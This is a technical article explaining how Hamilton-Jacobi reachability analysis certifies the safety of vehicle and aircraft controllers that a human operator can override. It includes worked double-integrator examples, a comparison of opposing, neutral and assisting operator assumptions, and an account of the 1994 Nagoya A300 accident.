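# Certifying the safety of learned controllers that a human can override, using reachability analysis

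## Reachable sets and what they certify

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, determines which states a physical system can reach and which it can avoid, given the limits on its controls. Engineers have used it for automatic landing, aerial refuelling and collision avoidance between aircraft, and later for cars that share the road with human drivers. It usually produces a map of the states from which a safe course of action still exists. Such maps have become more attractive as neural networks take over parts of driving and robotics, because nobody can establish a large network's worst-case behaviour by inspecting it, as Weekly and Bayen point out in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026).

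Consider a vehicle on a straight track with a wall at the end. Two numbers describe it well enough for the purpose, its position and its speed, and together they make up its state, x. The state changes according to a rule f, the dynamics:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

Here u is the automation's input and d is the input of the human operator, who also has pedals. Each input has a limited range, called its authority, because braking force is limited. A program chooses u from the state at every moment. Increasingly, that program is a learned policy, a controller (usually a neural network) that engineers train and then hold fixed. The engineer must also decide which states count as failure. The constraint set contains all the others, which here means all positions short of the wall, perhaps with a speed limit added.

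A state can lie in the constraint set even though the system can no longer avoid leaving it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle exactly at the position limit and still moving forward. Its braking force is limited, so inertia carries it past the limit. The web explainer *What is Safety Analysis for Autonomous Systems?* uses the example of a driver who rounds a corner and finds a deer in the road, where the problem is to determine when the car becomes "doomed to crash". The safe set excludes such states and consists of those from which the system can stay in the constraint set, under stated assumptions about every input.

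### Why the calculation runs backwards

Forward reachability finds every state the system could reach from the states in which it might begin. Backward reachability finds every state that leads to a failed state. For both directions, Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* distinguishes reach *sets* from reach *tubes*. A reach set contains the states that trajectories occupy at exactly one specified time, while a reach tube contains the states they pass through at any time up to then.

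Certifying safety requires the reachable tube, which covers the whole time interval. A calculation that checks only the final instant would count a vehicle as safe even if it had driven into a forbidden region and out the other side before then. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) rule this out in their proof by letting the adversary freeze any trajectory that would otherwise leave the forbidden region.

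Mitchell proves that forward and backward calculations agree on whether a system stays safe under every possible input. The direction matters only when someone or something can choose the input, because only the backward reachable tube always correctly determines whether a safe input exists. The corresponding forward constructions provide no information about this.

Mitchell's example is a point that drifts to the right at speed 1 and can move up or down at speeds up to 1. The starting region ends at 2 on the horizontal axis and the obstacle begins at 5, so the point has at least three units of time to steer. From every start it can get round an obstacle that extends 2 units above and below the centre line, but from some starts it cannot get round one that extends 4 units. The backward tube of the obstacle is a wedge in front of it containing the states from which a collision is unavoidable.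 The wedge is 2 units long for the small obstacle and 4 for the large one, and only the longer wedge touches the starting region. The forward tube, which collects the states that some start reaches whatever the input, can both flag a collision that is avoidable and miss one that is not. From a tall starting region it runs into the small obstacle, which every start can avoid, and from a short one it stops before the large obstacle, which some starts must hit. These errors arise because the forward construction fixes the input first and then looks for a starting state to go with it, whereas someone steering the point sees its state before picking an input.

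In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) apply reachability analysis to an automated car driving next to a human-driven one. A planner that works forwards computes everywhere the other car could be and avoids all of it. That region grows with the time horizon until the planner can find only very cautious plans or none. The backward calculation assumes that the automated car will see the other car swerve and can swerve in response, so it excludes only states in which the response would come too late. Leung and colleagues did the backward calculation in advance and stored the result in a look-up table, which their controller consulted 100 times a second.

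### From yes or no to a margin

Whether a state is doomed is a yes-or-no matter, and those are awkward to compute over a continuum of states. The standard way round is to compute a number whose sign carries the answer. Let l(x) be the margin to failure at state x, typically the distance to the nearest failed state, counted as negative once the system has failed. If the automation has the controls to itself, the value function for a horizon of length t is

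V(x, t) = max over input signals u of [ min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ t of l(x(τ)) ]

V is the smallest safety margin the vehicle reaches over the next t seconds under the best way of driving. (Strictly, the outer maximum is a supremum, which the inputs may approach without reaching.) If V(x, t) ≥ 0, the vehicle can stay in the constraint set for the next t seconds, and if V(x, t) < 0, it will leave the set within that time whatever the inputs.

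A second input turns this into a game. The automation chooses u to maximize the smallest margin, while d, which can represent an operator or a gust of wind, is chosen to minimize it. The definition must then specify what information each choice can depend on. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) sets out the convention that d follows a non-anticipative strategy, which means it may respond to the current and past values of u but not to future ones. Access to the current value gives d a slight advantage. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this advantage deliberately because any error it causes enlarges the unsafe set.

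### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Nobody can try out every input signal from every state. Dynamic programming makes that unnecessary, because the best margin over a horizon t follows from the best margins of neighbouring states over a slightly shorter horizon. Taken to the limit of infinitely small steps, this relation becomes a partial differential equation. With t as the time still to run, and in the form that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use for a single input, it reads

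min{ −∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

The second input enters through H, the Hamiltonian, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, write for two players as

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each component of the state, and the dynamics f give how fast each component changes over time. Their dot product is the rate at which the system gains or loses safety. H, the only term in the equation that contains the dynamics, is that rate when the automation's input maximizes it and d minimizes it.

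The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes as the horizon gets longer. It is never positive, since a longer trial can only lower the worst margin or leave it unchanged. The expression l(x) − V(x, t) keeps V from exceeding the current margin; without it, a vehicle that had gone through the wall and come back would count as safe. The outer minimum means that at every state one of the two expressions is zero and the other is not negative. Either the worst moment is the present one and V equals l, or the worst moment lies ahead and V changes with the horizon at the rate H. When no time is left, V is the current margin, so V(x, 0) = l(x). Some works, such as *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024), count clock time towards a fixed end instead, which only flips the sign of the time derivative.

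V usually has creases, where the nearest danger changes from one to another, and it has no gradient there. Mathematicians therefore look for the *viscosity solution*, a generalised solution that can have creases and that coincides with the value function.

For many systems, V(x, t) stops changing once the horizon is long enough, and the states where the limit V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set within the constraint set. The same calculation yields a controller, which applies the input u that attains the maximum in H. This input raises V fastest, or lets it fall most slowly, against the worst d. In Wang and colleagues' example of a small car on a race track, the input is always full acceleration or full braking combined with the hardest possible left or right turn, depending on the signs of two components of the gradient. The car can follow any commands while V is positive and needs the safety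 controller only at V = 0. Engineers build safety filters on this principle.

Wang and colleagues call a function of this sort a safety certificate. It replaces a question about infinitely many trajectories with a check of whether, at each state on the boundary of the set, some input keeps V from falling. V(x) ≥ 0 proves that a safe input exists at x, but it does not prove that a learned policy will choose that input.

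### A safe set worked out by hand

For the simplest vehicle no computer is necessary. The double integrator has position x1 and speed x2, and its input is the acceleration. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it as a test case, with position and speed both confined to within 5 of zero and an acceleration limit of 0.5. Let the limit be a in general, so that

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = w, with −a ≤ w ≤ a

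When the automation shares the controls with an operator, a is the net braking authority, which is the deceleration the automation can still count on after the operator's input. That input may oppose the automation's braking, add to it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the vehicle is moving right, so x2 > 0. Under full braking its speed after a time t is x2 − at. It stops at t = x2/a, having covered a distance of x2²/(2a). No other input stops it in less, because any weaker braking leaves it faster at every moment and so further along. If the stopping point lies beyond 5, the vehicle is doomed. If not, it can brake, come to rest and stay there for ever with w = 0. Moving right, it is therefore safe exactly when

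x2²/(2a) ≤ 5 − x1

provided it starts within the limits. Moving left, the condition is x2²/(2a) ≤ 5 + x1. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* arrives at the same expression for a single wall, the distance to the wall less the stopping distance. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as an emergency stop in front of an obstacle, again with a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed.

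The whole value function is available too. With the margin l(x) = min(5 − |x1|, 5 − |x2|), a vehicle that is moving right has

V(x) = min{ 5 − x1 − x2²/(2a), 5 + x1, 5 − x2 }

The first entry is the gap that remains after an emergency stop. The other two are the starting state's margins to the left-hand limit and to the speed limit, and full braking makes neither worse. Where the first entry is the smallest, the gradient of V is (−1, −x2/a), and the rate of change of V is −x2 − (x2/a)w. Full braking, w = −a, maximises this rate and gives −x2 + x2 = 0. So H is zero, as the equation requires once the value function has stopped changing.

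With a = 0.5, the condition becomes x2² ≤ 5 − x1. The highest safe speed is √5 (about 2.24) in the middle of the track and reaches its maximum of √10 (about 3.16) at the far left. This is below the constraint set's speed limit of 5, which would restrict the safe set only if a were above 1.25. The safe set covers about 42 per cent of the constraint set.

### What a grid can hold

Systems with more complicated dynamics rarely have a formula for V, so the classical method is to solve the equation on a grid over the state space. The program starts with V = l at every grid point. It then estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, evaluates H, moves V forward by a small time step, and caps the result at l. It repeats these steps until the values settle. As the grid spacing shrinks, well-designed schemes converge to the true solution.

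The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues' race car has five variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and their grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 has about 159 million points. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) counts 10¹² cells for six variables with 100 points along each, which would fill four terabytes at four bytes per cell. Halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies the number of points by 32 and the computation by about 64, because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps.

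In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put the limit of even the best grid methods at six continuous dimensions, and Wang and colleagues gave the same figure in November 2026. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues had found four or five dimensions "slow but feasible", so two decades of faster hardware have added perhaps one or two. The newest grid solver, by Weekly and Bayen, recomputes a three-dimensional collision-avoidance problem 112 times a second on a single workstation graphics card, fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. It solves a four-dimensional problem with 51 points a side in 0.22 seconds. But the solver stops at four dimensions, and its designers state that the exponential growth with dimension is unchanged. Six dimensions at the same resolution would need about 70 gigabytes for one copy of V, and their card has 20.

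Other methods give up the grid. Bansal and colleagues describe fast formulas for linear systems, and splitting a system into smaller subsystems, which depends on the structure of its dynamics. *Scalable Fixed-Point Framework for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Park and Osher, 2026) reports computing times that hardly depend on dimension, and *HJ-Gauss* replaces the grid with random sampling. Neural solvers go furthest. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) learns value functions in up to 80 dimensions. In higher dimensions, however, there is no reference solution to check the results against. In the ten-dimensional quadrotor test of *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), computing a grid solution was infeasible, so every method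 that needed the true values had to be left out of the comparison.

A grid solution is an approximation, and the standard scheme does not guarantee that it is an inner approximation, one whose errors all fall on the cautious side. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a four-dimensional pursuit problem, and theirs produced an unsafe tube 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller. Most of the gap came from two numerical settings unrelated to the vehicles, including the treatment of the grid's outer edge. When both settings were aligned, the gap fell to 0.6 per cent or less.

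### What the certificate takes as given

Even an exact V is valid only for the dynamics, constraint set, horizon and input bounds used to compute it. In the double integrator, the brakes respond at once. If they take half a second to respond, a vehicle in mid-track at the certified limit of 2.24 travels another 1.1 units before it starts to slow, and it hits the wall. An engineer who is unsure of a parameter can include it in d, which the adversary controls. Mitchell and colleagues call this robust but potentially pessimistic, because it lets a constant parameter vary from moment to moment.

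The constraint set covers only the failures that someone specified. In Oh and colleagues' racing simulator, failure means leaving the track or touching another car, so a spin that ends on the track does not count. A short time horizon can also miss a crash that is already unavoidable. With a = 0.5, a vehicle in mid-track at speed 3 comfortably passes a one-second test but hits the wall after two seconds, even under full braking.

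The certificate also depends on the bounds on the inputs. If a wet road cuts the braking authority from 0.5 to 0.4, a vehicle at the certified limit needs 6.25 units to stop but has only 5, so it hits the wall at speed 1. Tests can measure what the brakes deliver, and the travel of the operator's pedals is just as easy to look up. But the calculation also needs a rule for how the operator will use those pedals. The minimum over d in the Hamiltonian sets this rule to the worst case, in which the operator does the most dangerous thing the controls allow at every instant.

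## Three assumptions about the operator: opposing, neutral, assisting

The worst case is only one of the assumptions an engineer can make about the operator. Matni and Oishi (2009), in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, calculate a system's safe set separately for an operator who fights the automation and does everything wrong, one who leaves the controls alone, and one who helps and does everything right. They use these cases instead of a detailed model of the operator because such models are extremely hard to build and often do not carry over to other systems.

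The automation chooses its input u from an interval U, and the operator chooses an input d from an interval D that includes positive and negative values. C is the constraint set. The automation's input depends only on the vehicle's state, so the automation responds to the operator's input only through its effect on that state.

### The definitions and their quantifiers

Matni and Oishi define three kinds of set:

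- An *invariant* set contains the states in C from which, for every d in D, there is a u in U that keeps the system in C for all future time.
- A *user-invariant* set contains the states in C from which there is such a u for every d in D′, where D′ is some part of D.
- A *user-assisted-invariant* set contains the states in C from which there is a pair of inputs, d in D′ and u in U, that keeps the system in C for all future time.

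All three assumptions require only that a suitable u exists, because the automation always acts to keep the system safe. They differ in the operator's role. "For every d" treats the operator as an opponent, and narrowing D to D′ weakens that opponent. If D′ = {0}, the automation acts alone. "There is a d" treats the operator as a partner on whom the guarantee depends. In a user-invariant set, the operator may help but does not have to. Some user-assisted-invariant states lie outside the set for D′ = {0}, and there the operator must act because the automation alone can no longer prevent a failure.

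In the computation, each assumption enters through the Hamiltonian and nowhere else:

opposing: H = max over u in U of min over d in αD of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

neutral: H = max over u in U of ∇V · f(x, u, 0)

assisting: H = max over u in U of max over d in αD of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Matni and Oishi then solve ∂V/∂t = min{0, H}, again starting from l(x). The minimum with zero replaces the cap at l(x), so V can fall but never rise as the horizon lengthens. States with V ≥ 0 are *safe* under the first Hamiltonian, *marginally safe* under the second and *recoverably safe* under the third.

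The factor α, between 0 and 1, scales the operator's authority. If D runs from −3 to 3, then α = 2/3 limits the operator to inputs from −2 to 2. An engineer can repeat the calculation with different values of α to obtain several safe sets and several recoverably safe sets.

### Why the sets are nested

A larger α gives the operator more choices, so the minimum over αD for an opposing operator cannot rise, and the maximum for an assisting operator cannot fall. The neutral Hamiltonian, which sets the operator's input to zero, lies between the two because αD always contains zero. At every state and for every gradient, the Hamiltonians are therefore ordered from lowest for the strongest opponent to highest for the strongest helper.

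Platzer (2015), in *Differential Hybrid Games*, proves a comparison result that extends this order from the Hamiltonians to the value functions. If two equations of this type start from the same function, and one has the larger Hamiltonian everywhere, then its solution is at least as large everywhere. A state with V ≥ 0 against a strong opponent therefore also has V ≥ 0 against a weak one, with a neutral operator and with a helpful one. The safe set for the largest α is the innermost set, and the recoverably safe set for the largest α is the outermost. From a state outside the outermost set, the system cannot be kept safe even if the controller and the operator both do their best. Matni and Oishi write all these inclusions as strict, but two neighbouring sets can coincide, for instance when the operator's input does not affect the danger.

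### The double integrator with two drivers

Matni and Oishi's worked example is the double integrator, with position and speed again confined to the range −5 to 5. The acceleration is now the sum u + d, and the automation and the operator can each command any value from −3 to 3.

The Hamiltonian contains the term p(u + d), where p is the derivative of V with respect to speed. The automation picks the sign of u that maximizes pu, which contributes 3|p|. An opposing operator with α = 2/3 subtracts 2|p|, leaving |p|. A neutral operator leaves 3|p| unchanged, and a fully assisting one raises it to 6|p|. The resulting Hamiltonians are those of a vehicle with a single driver and an acceleration limit a of 1, 3 or 6. The stopping-distance rule for a vehicle moving right, x2²/(2a) ≤ 5 − x1, therefore still holds with these values of a.

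Take a vehicle at position 4 with speed 3, which has 1 unit of track left. It needs 4.5 units to stop against the opposing operator, 1.5 with the neutral one and 0.75 with the assisting one, so only assistance saves it. Matni and Oishi simulate all three cases from this state, and only the assisted trajectory stays inside the limits. It comes to rest at 4.75. The other two cross the limit at speeds of about 2.6 and 1.7. Full assistance is more than the situation demands, since a net braking of 4.5 would be just enough and the operator would have to supply only 1.5 of it. (One line of the paper gives the required input as 3·sign(x2), which would speed the vehicle up. The sign should be negative, as it is in the simulation.)

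Integrating the stopping rule over the constraint set gives the share of the set that can be certified under each assumption. When a is at least 1.25, the share is 1 − 5/(12a). Below that value, the vehicle can no longer use the full range of speeds, and the share is (2/15)√(20a).

| Operator | Net braking a | Distance to stop from speed 3 | Share of the constraint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, up to 3 (α = 1) | 0 | never stops | 0% |
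| Opposing, up to 2 (α = 2/3) | 1 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Opposing, up to 1 (α = 1/3) | 2 | 2.25 | 79% |
| Neutral | 3 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Assisting, up to 1.5 (α = 1/2) | 4.5 | 1 | 91% |
| Assisting, up to 3 (α = 1) | 6 | 0.75 | 93% |

Opposition shrinks the neutral set far more than assistance enlarges it. An opponent limited to 2 removes 26 percentage points, while a helper with the full 3 adds only 7, because the stopping distance varies as 1/a. Raising the opponent's limit from 2 to 3 causes the largest loss of any unit increase, reducing the share from 60 per cent to zero.

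An opposing operator with full authority can cancel any braking, so a moving vehicle coasts at constant speed until it meets a limit. As the horizon grows, the safe set shrinks to the states at rest, which form a line with no area. An operator with more authority than the automation could push even a vehicle at rest past a limit. Platzer describes the same threshold for an airship avoiding an obstacle in gusty air. If the turbulence is stronger than the propeller, the airship cannot manoeuvre at all. If the propeller is stronger than wind and turbulence combined, it can overpower both. In between, the airship has to manoeuvre cleverly and in good time.

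### What "safe" does not cover

Matni and Oishi's first lemma establishes only that their safe and marginally safe sets are user-invariant, which means safe for operator inputs inside αD. The word "safe" wrongly suggests that the operator can do anything. A safe set is invariant for every operator input only if α = 1, and in the double integrator the safe set for α = 1 has no area.

In this example a single number for each state gives the amount of opposition it can bear. For a vehicle moving right, the largest opposing input from which the automation can still save it is

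m(x) = 3 − x2² / (2(5 − x1))

The safe set for α = 2/3 consists of the states with m ≥ 2, the marginally safe set of those with m ≥ 0, and the recoverably safe set for α = 1 of those with m ≥ −3. When m is negative, its magnitude is the amount of help the vehicle needs. At position 4 and speed 3, m is −1.5. At mid-track and the same speed, m is 2.1, so that state is barely safe for α = 2/3.

Now the vehicle starts in mid-track at speed 3, and the operator presses the accelerator fully, beyond the assumed limit of 2. The automation immediately brakes as hard as it can, but the two inputs cancel and the speed stays at 3. The vehicle leaves the safe set at position 0.5, after 0.17 time units. It leaves the marginally safe set at position 3.5, after 1.17 time units, and from there the automation cannot stop it alone. It leaves the recoverably safe set at position 4.25, after 1.42 time units,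 and nothing can then prevent it from crossing the position limit at time 1.67. The operator's input alone causes these transitions, since the dynamics and the automation's behaviour do not change. If the operator releases the accelerator at position 2, the automation still stops the vehicle at position 3.5. If the operator releases it at position 4, only active braking by the same operator can keep the vehicle within the limit, and that braking has to begin within 0.18 time units.

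Matni and Oishi deliberately do not have the automation enforce the safety-preserving input at the boundaries of the sets, so the operator can cross from one class into the next. They call the bound on the operator's input a recommendation and say that exceeding it inside a user-invariant set will not cause failure. This is true of a brief excess, which at worst leaves the vehicle in a lower class, but not of a sustained one.

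The source of α therefore matters a great deal. The claim that a driver will use only two-thirds of the pedal's travel is a prediction about behaviour. For their aircraft example, Matni and Oishi limit the opposing pilot to 25 per cent of the normal range and call this a reasonable estimate of normal operation. *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* (2008), their forerunner to that work, uses the same figure with much the same justification. Neither paper cites measurements of pilots to support it. A designer could enforce the limit by building it into the controls, but the operator could then no longer command full input when that is the right response.

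The other two assumptions are just as specific. A neutral operator commands exactly zero, but the meaning of zero depends on the model. In the aircraft example, the pilot's input is a reference for the flight-path angle, so an input of zero is still a command. The assisting operator, in the third Hamiltonian, applies the best possible input at every instant. Matni and Oishi (2008) describe this as a pilot as precise as any automaton.

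### Who moves first

"For every d there is a u" does not specify how much information about the operator's input d is available to the automation when it chooses its own input u. If u and d are entire input signals, the phrase literally means that the automation chooses u with access to everything the operator will do from then on, which no real automation has. The opposing Hamiltonian reverses this order, so the operator responds to the automation's current input. The calculation therefore gives the operator the advantage that the definition gives the automation.

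*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that fits the calculation, in which a state is safe if, for every non-anticipative strategy of the opponent, the controller has an input signal that avoids failure. For the airship, Platzer's physical reason for this order is that the propeller has to act before anyone knows what the turbulence will do next.

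Whether the order makes a difference depends on the dynamics. At any state, and for any gradient,

max over u of min over d of ∇V · f ≤ min over d of max over u of ∇V · f

because whoever chooses last never does worse for it. If the two sides are equal for every state and every gradient, the system satisfies *Isaacs' condition*, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, a pioneer of the theory of such games. In that case, as Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, explain, the game has the same value function whichever way round one sets it up.

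Isaacs' condition can fail when one input changes the effect of the other. Suppose the automation steers, with u anywhere from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), while the operator controls a gear lever with two positions, forward (d = 1) and reverse (d = −1). Reversing flips the direction in which a given steering angle turns the vehicle. If safety at some moment depends only on turning clockwise, the margin grows at the rate ud. If the automation must commit first, the operator can pick the gear that turns the vehicle the wrong way, so the automation's best choice is to keep the wheels straight, for a rate of 0. If the operator commits first, the automation can steer to match the gear, for a rate of 1. A certificate that assumes the operator commits first does not guarantee safety if the operator can change gear after the automation has set the steering.

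Buckdahn and colleagues restore a single value for such games by letting both players randomise their inputs over short intervals. In the gear-lever example, an operator who sets the lever at random with even odds keeps the expected rate at zero however the automation steers. But the value of a randomised game is an expected payoff, so it guarantees less than a certificate that covers every trajectory.

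For separable inputs the difficulty does not arise. Suppose the dynamics have the form

f(x, u, d) = f₀(x) + g(x)u + e(x)d

Isaacs' condition holds automatically for systems of this form, although *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) lists it as an assumption. The product ∇V · f splits into three terms, one containing only u and another only d. The automation maximises the u term and the operator minimises the d term. Neither choice affects the other's term, so the operator gains nothing by seeing u first. In the double integrator, the most harmful operator input while the vehicle moves right is to push right, whatever the automation does. By the same reasoning, the automation does not need d to choose its input, so an input that depends on the state alone is enough.

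Even for separable inputs, the order in which the two sides choose their inputs still matters when their authorities are exactly equal. If the vehicle starts at rest with α = 1 and the automation knows the operator's whole input in advance, it can cancel every push as it comes, and the vehicle never moves. Hirsch and colleagues construct a strategy for an opponent who can instead respond to the automation's current input. In this example, the operator would push at full strength in the direction of the automation's first impulse and never let up. By the time the automation cancels the push, the vehicle has picked up a little speed, and the automation has no authority left to remove it. The automation can make that speed as small as it likes, so the vehicle survives any fixed horizon, but given unlimited time it drifts out of the constraint set, so the last remaining part of the safe set is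 lost too. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about boundary questions of this kind, and with any spare braking the automation would bring the vehicle back to rest. Isaacs' condition deserves more attention, because operators do have levers and switches that change the effect of the automation's commands.

### Whether to treat the operator as a disturbance

Giving the opponent all of D makes the guarantee independent of the operator's psychology. It holds whether the operator is confused, panicking or malicious. Operators can also oppose the automation without bad intent. Matni and Oishi took up the subject because of the 1994 Airbus A300 accident at Nagoya, in which the crew fought their autopilot without realising that they had switched it into a climb. An assumption that operators do not oppose the automation would have been false in that accident, when a guarantee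 was needed.

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a system judging whether a collision is still avoidable should be conservative rather than risky. They also see a drawback in too much conservatism, since a car that decides too early that a collision is unavoidable will prepare for the impact when it could have swerved.

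Matni and Oishi reply that treating the operator's full range of inputs as a disturbance often leaves an empty safe set, and that in many systems it is neither realistic nor necessary. In their 2008 paper, they give the example of an aircraft that may have to break off its landing and climb away. They argue that under the worst-case analysis, guaranteeing a safe climb would have meant never landing.

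The worst-case set can be useless as a guide to operation, as the objection shows, and still be correct. In the double integrator, no usable safe set exists at α = 1 because the automation has no more authority than the person it would have to overrule. Reducing α to 2/3 certifies 60 per cent of the constraint set without adding any braking. The certification relies instead on an assumption about the operator's conduct, which needs its own evidence.

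Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, look for a middle way. They study finite-state systems in which the human and the machine take turns. They also find that treating the human as an adversary often leaves no controller that can guarantee safety. They instead assume that the human wants the system to be safe but has other aims as well and will not follow step-by-step orders. An algorithm then searches for an *adviser*, a rule that forbids certain human inputs in certain states. Among the advisers that allow the machine to keep the system safe, it selects one that restricts the human least, measured as a long-run average in the worst case. For example, advising a pedestrian never to cross the street would prevent collisions, but it is far more limiting than advising against crossing when a car is close. In the paper's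 assembly example, where a worker and a robot join parts at the same bench, the adviser rules out reaching for a part that the robot is holding.

Unlike the factor α, an adviser imposes restrictions that depend on the state. In the double integrator, the operator could use the full range of inputs inside the marginally safe set and, on its boundary, any input that doesn't push towards the nearer danger. On the boundary, the automation's braking of 3 is just enough to stop the vehicle at the limit. Under this rule the whole marginally safe set, 86 per cent of the constraint set, stays safe, compared with 60 per cent when the operator keeps to inputs of at most 2 everywhere. The rule rarely restricts the operator, but safety depends on perfect compliance at the few moments when it applies. If the human ignores the advice, Tumova and Dimarogonas's method supplies a substitute adviser for the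 new situation, where one exists.

All these approaches assume that the automation acts to keep the system safe. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) consider how faults or flawed design can make the automation itself dangerous. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly intervened against the pilots. In their model, the pilot's and the automation's commands add up, as in the double integrator. A second model predicts what the pilot would do without assistance. A filter uses this prediction to set limits on the pilot's workload, measured by how large the pilot's commands are and how fast they change, and lets through only as much assistance as those limits allow. In simulations of an F-16 tracking a pitch command, the filter kept unsafe assistance from shifting the workload limits.

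The roles are now reversed, so there must be a pilot input that works for every input of the automation. If the automation of the double integrator pushes the wrong way with up to 2 while the operator brakes with 3, the net braking is again 1 and the safe set again covers 60 per cent. Uzun and Yildiz's filter always has a permissible option, because switching the automation off satisfies every constraint. That option depends on the assumption that a well-trained pilot keeps the aircraft stable unaided.

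## What an override changes: partial, blended and complete authority

Adding the operator's input to the automation's, as in the double integrator, is only one way to share a vehicle. In many designs the operator can also take something away from the automation: one control surface, part of its weight, or everything. Let v be the input that reaches the actuators, and let F(x, v) be the rate at which the vehicle's state then changes. An override leaves F alone. It changes the rule that turns the automation's u and the operator's d into v, and so it changes the dynamics f(x, u, d) in the Hamiltonian. Four rules cover most designs:

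- In a *partial override*, the operator replaces one channel of the input and the automation keeps the other: dx/dt = F(x, (d, u₂)).
- In *blending*, a weight λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two commands: dx/dt = F(x, (1 − λ)u + λd).
- In a *complete override*, the operator replaces everything: dx/dt = F(x, d).
- In a *filtered override*, a safety filter Φ has the last word over the operator: dx/dt = F(x, Φ(x, d)).

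Suppose the double integrator's actuators can supply an acceleration of at most 3 in either direction, whoever commands them. In the partial override, the operator takes over a channel that can supply up to 1, and the automation keeps one that can supply up to 2. In the blend, λ is 1/3. The table gives the guaranteed net braking, with the certified share of the constraint set in brackets. The first row repeats the earlier calculation, in which each side has its own limit of 3.

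| Rule | Opposing operator | Neutral operator | Assisting operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both inputs | 0 (0%) | 3 (86%) | 6 (93%) |
| Partial override | 1 (60%) | 2 (79%) | 3 (86%) |
| Blending, λ = 1/3 | 1 (60%) | 2 (79%) | 3 (86%) |
| Complete override | −3 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 3 (86%) |
| Filtered override | 3 (86%) | 3 (86%) | 3 (86%) |

When the inputs are added, a neutral operator does not reduce the automation's braking. In a blend, the operator's zero input counts as a command and reduces that braking from 3 to 2. At λ = 1/2, an opposing operator cancels the automation completely. The figures for the partial override rest on the assumption that the automation uses its remaining channel to keep the vehicle safe.

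### Partial override: the Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer triggered the go lever by mistake at 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet. This selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off above its glide path. Thirteen seconds later both autopilots came on, though neither pilot definitely says on the cockpit recording that they intend to use them.

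The small, fast elevators and the large, slow horizontal stabiliser on the tail control the aircraft's pitch. The stabiliser's angle, called the trim, determines the attitude that the aircraft settles into with no force on the control column. The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to the glide path, which moved the elevators. But the autopilot, still in go-around mode, kept control of the stabiliser and moved it to make the aircraft climb. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser went from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit. Meanwhile the aircraft descended towards the glide path, so the override appeared to be working.

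At 20:15:02, at about 510 feet, the captain took the controls, with the elevators near their nose-down limit. Nine seconds later the thrust levers moved forward for a go-around and the aircraft climbed steeply. The NTSB (1994), the American accident investigation board, found that the elevators were still fully nose-down at this point, but that the engines' thrust and the stabiliser together overpowered them. The nose rose to 52° and the speed fell to 78 knots. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground at about 20:15:45, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

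The captain had noticed the mode at once and mentioned it repeatedly, but in the NTSB's reading the crew apparently missed that the autopilot was moving the stabiliser. The trim wheel turned almost silently, there was no out-of-trim warning light, and the pilots' trim switches did nothing in this mode. Above 1,500 feet, a force of about 33 pounds on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, that force did not disconnect it, and pushing against the autopilot made the stabiliser move the opposite way. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission therefore lists the continued pushing among the causes of the stabiliser's movement.

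In the notation above, the applied input was v = (d, k₂(x)), where k₂ is the autopilot's fixed rule for the stabiliser. The Hamiltonian for an opposing operator is then

H = min over d of ∇V · F(x, (d, k₂(x)))

It contains no maximum, because no part of the automation was working to stay inside the flight envelope. The stabiliser was executing a climb.

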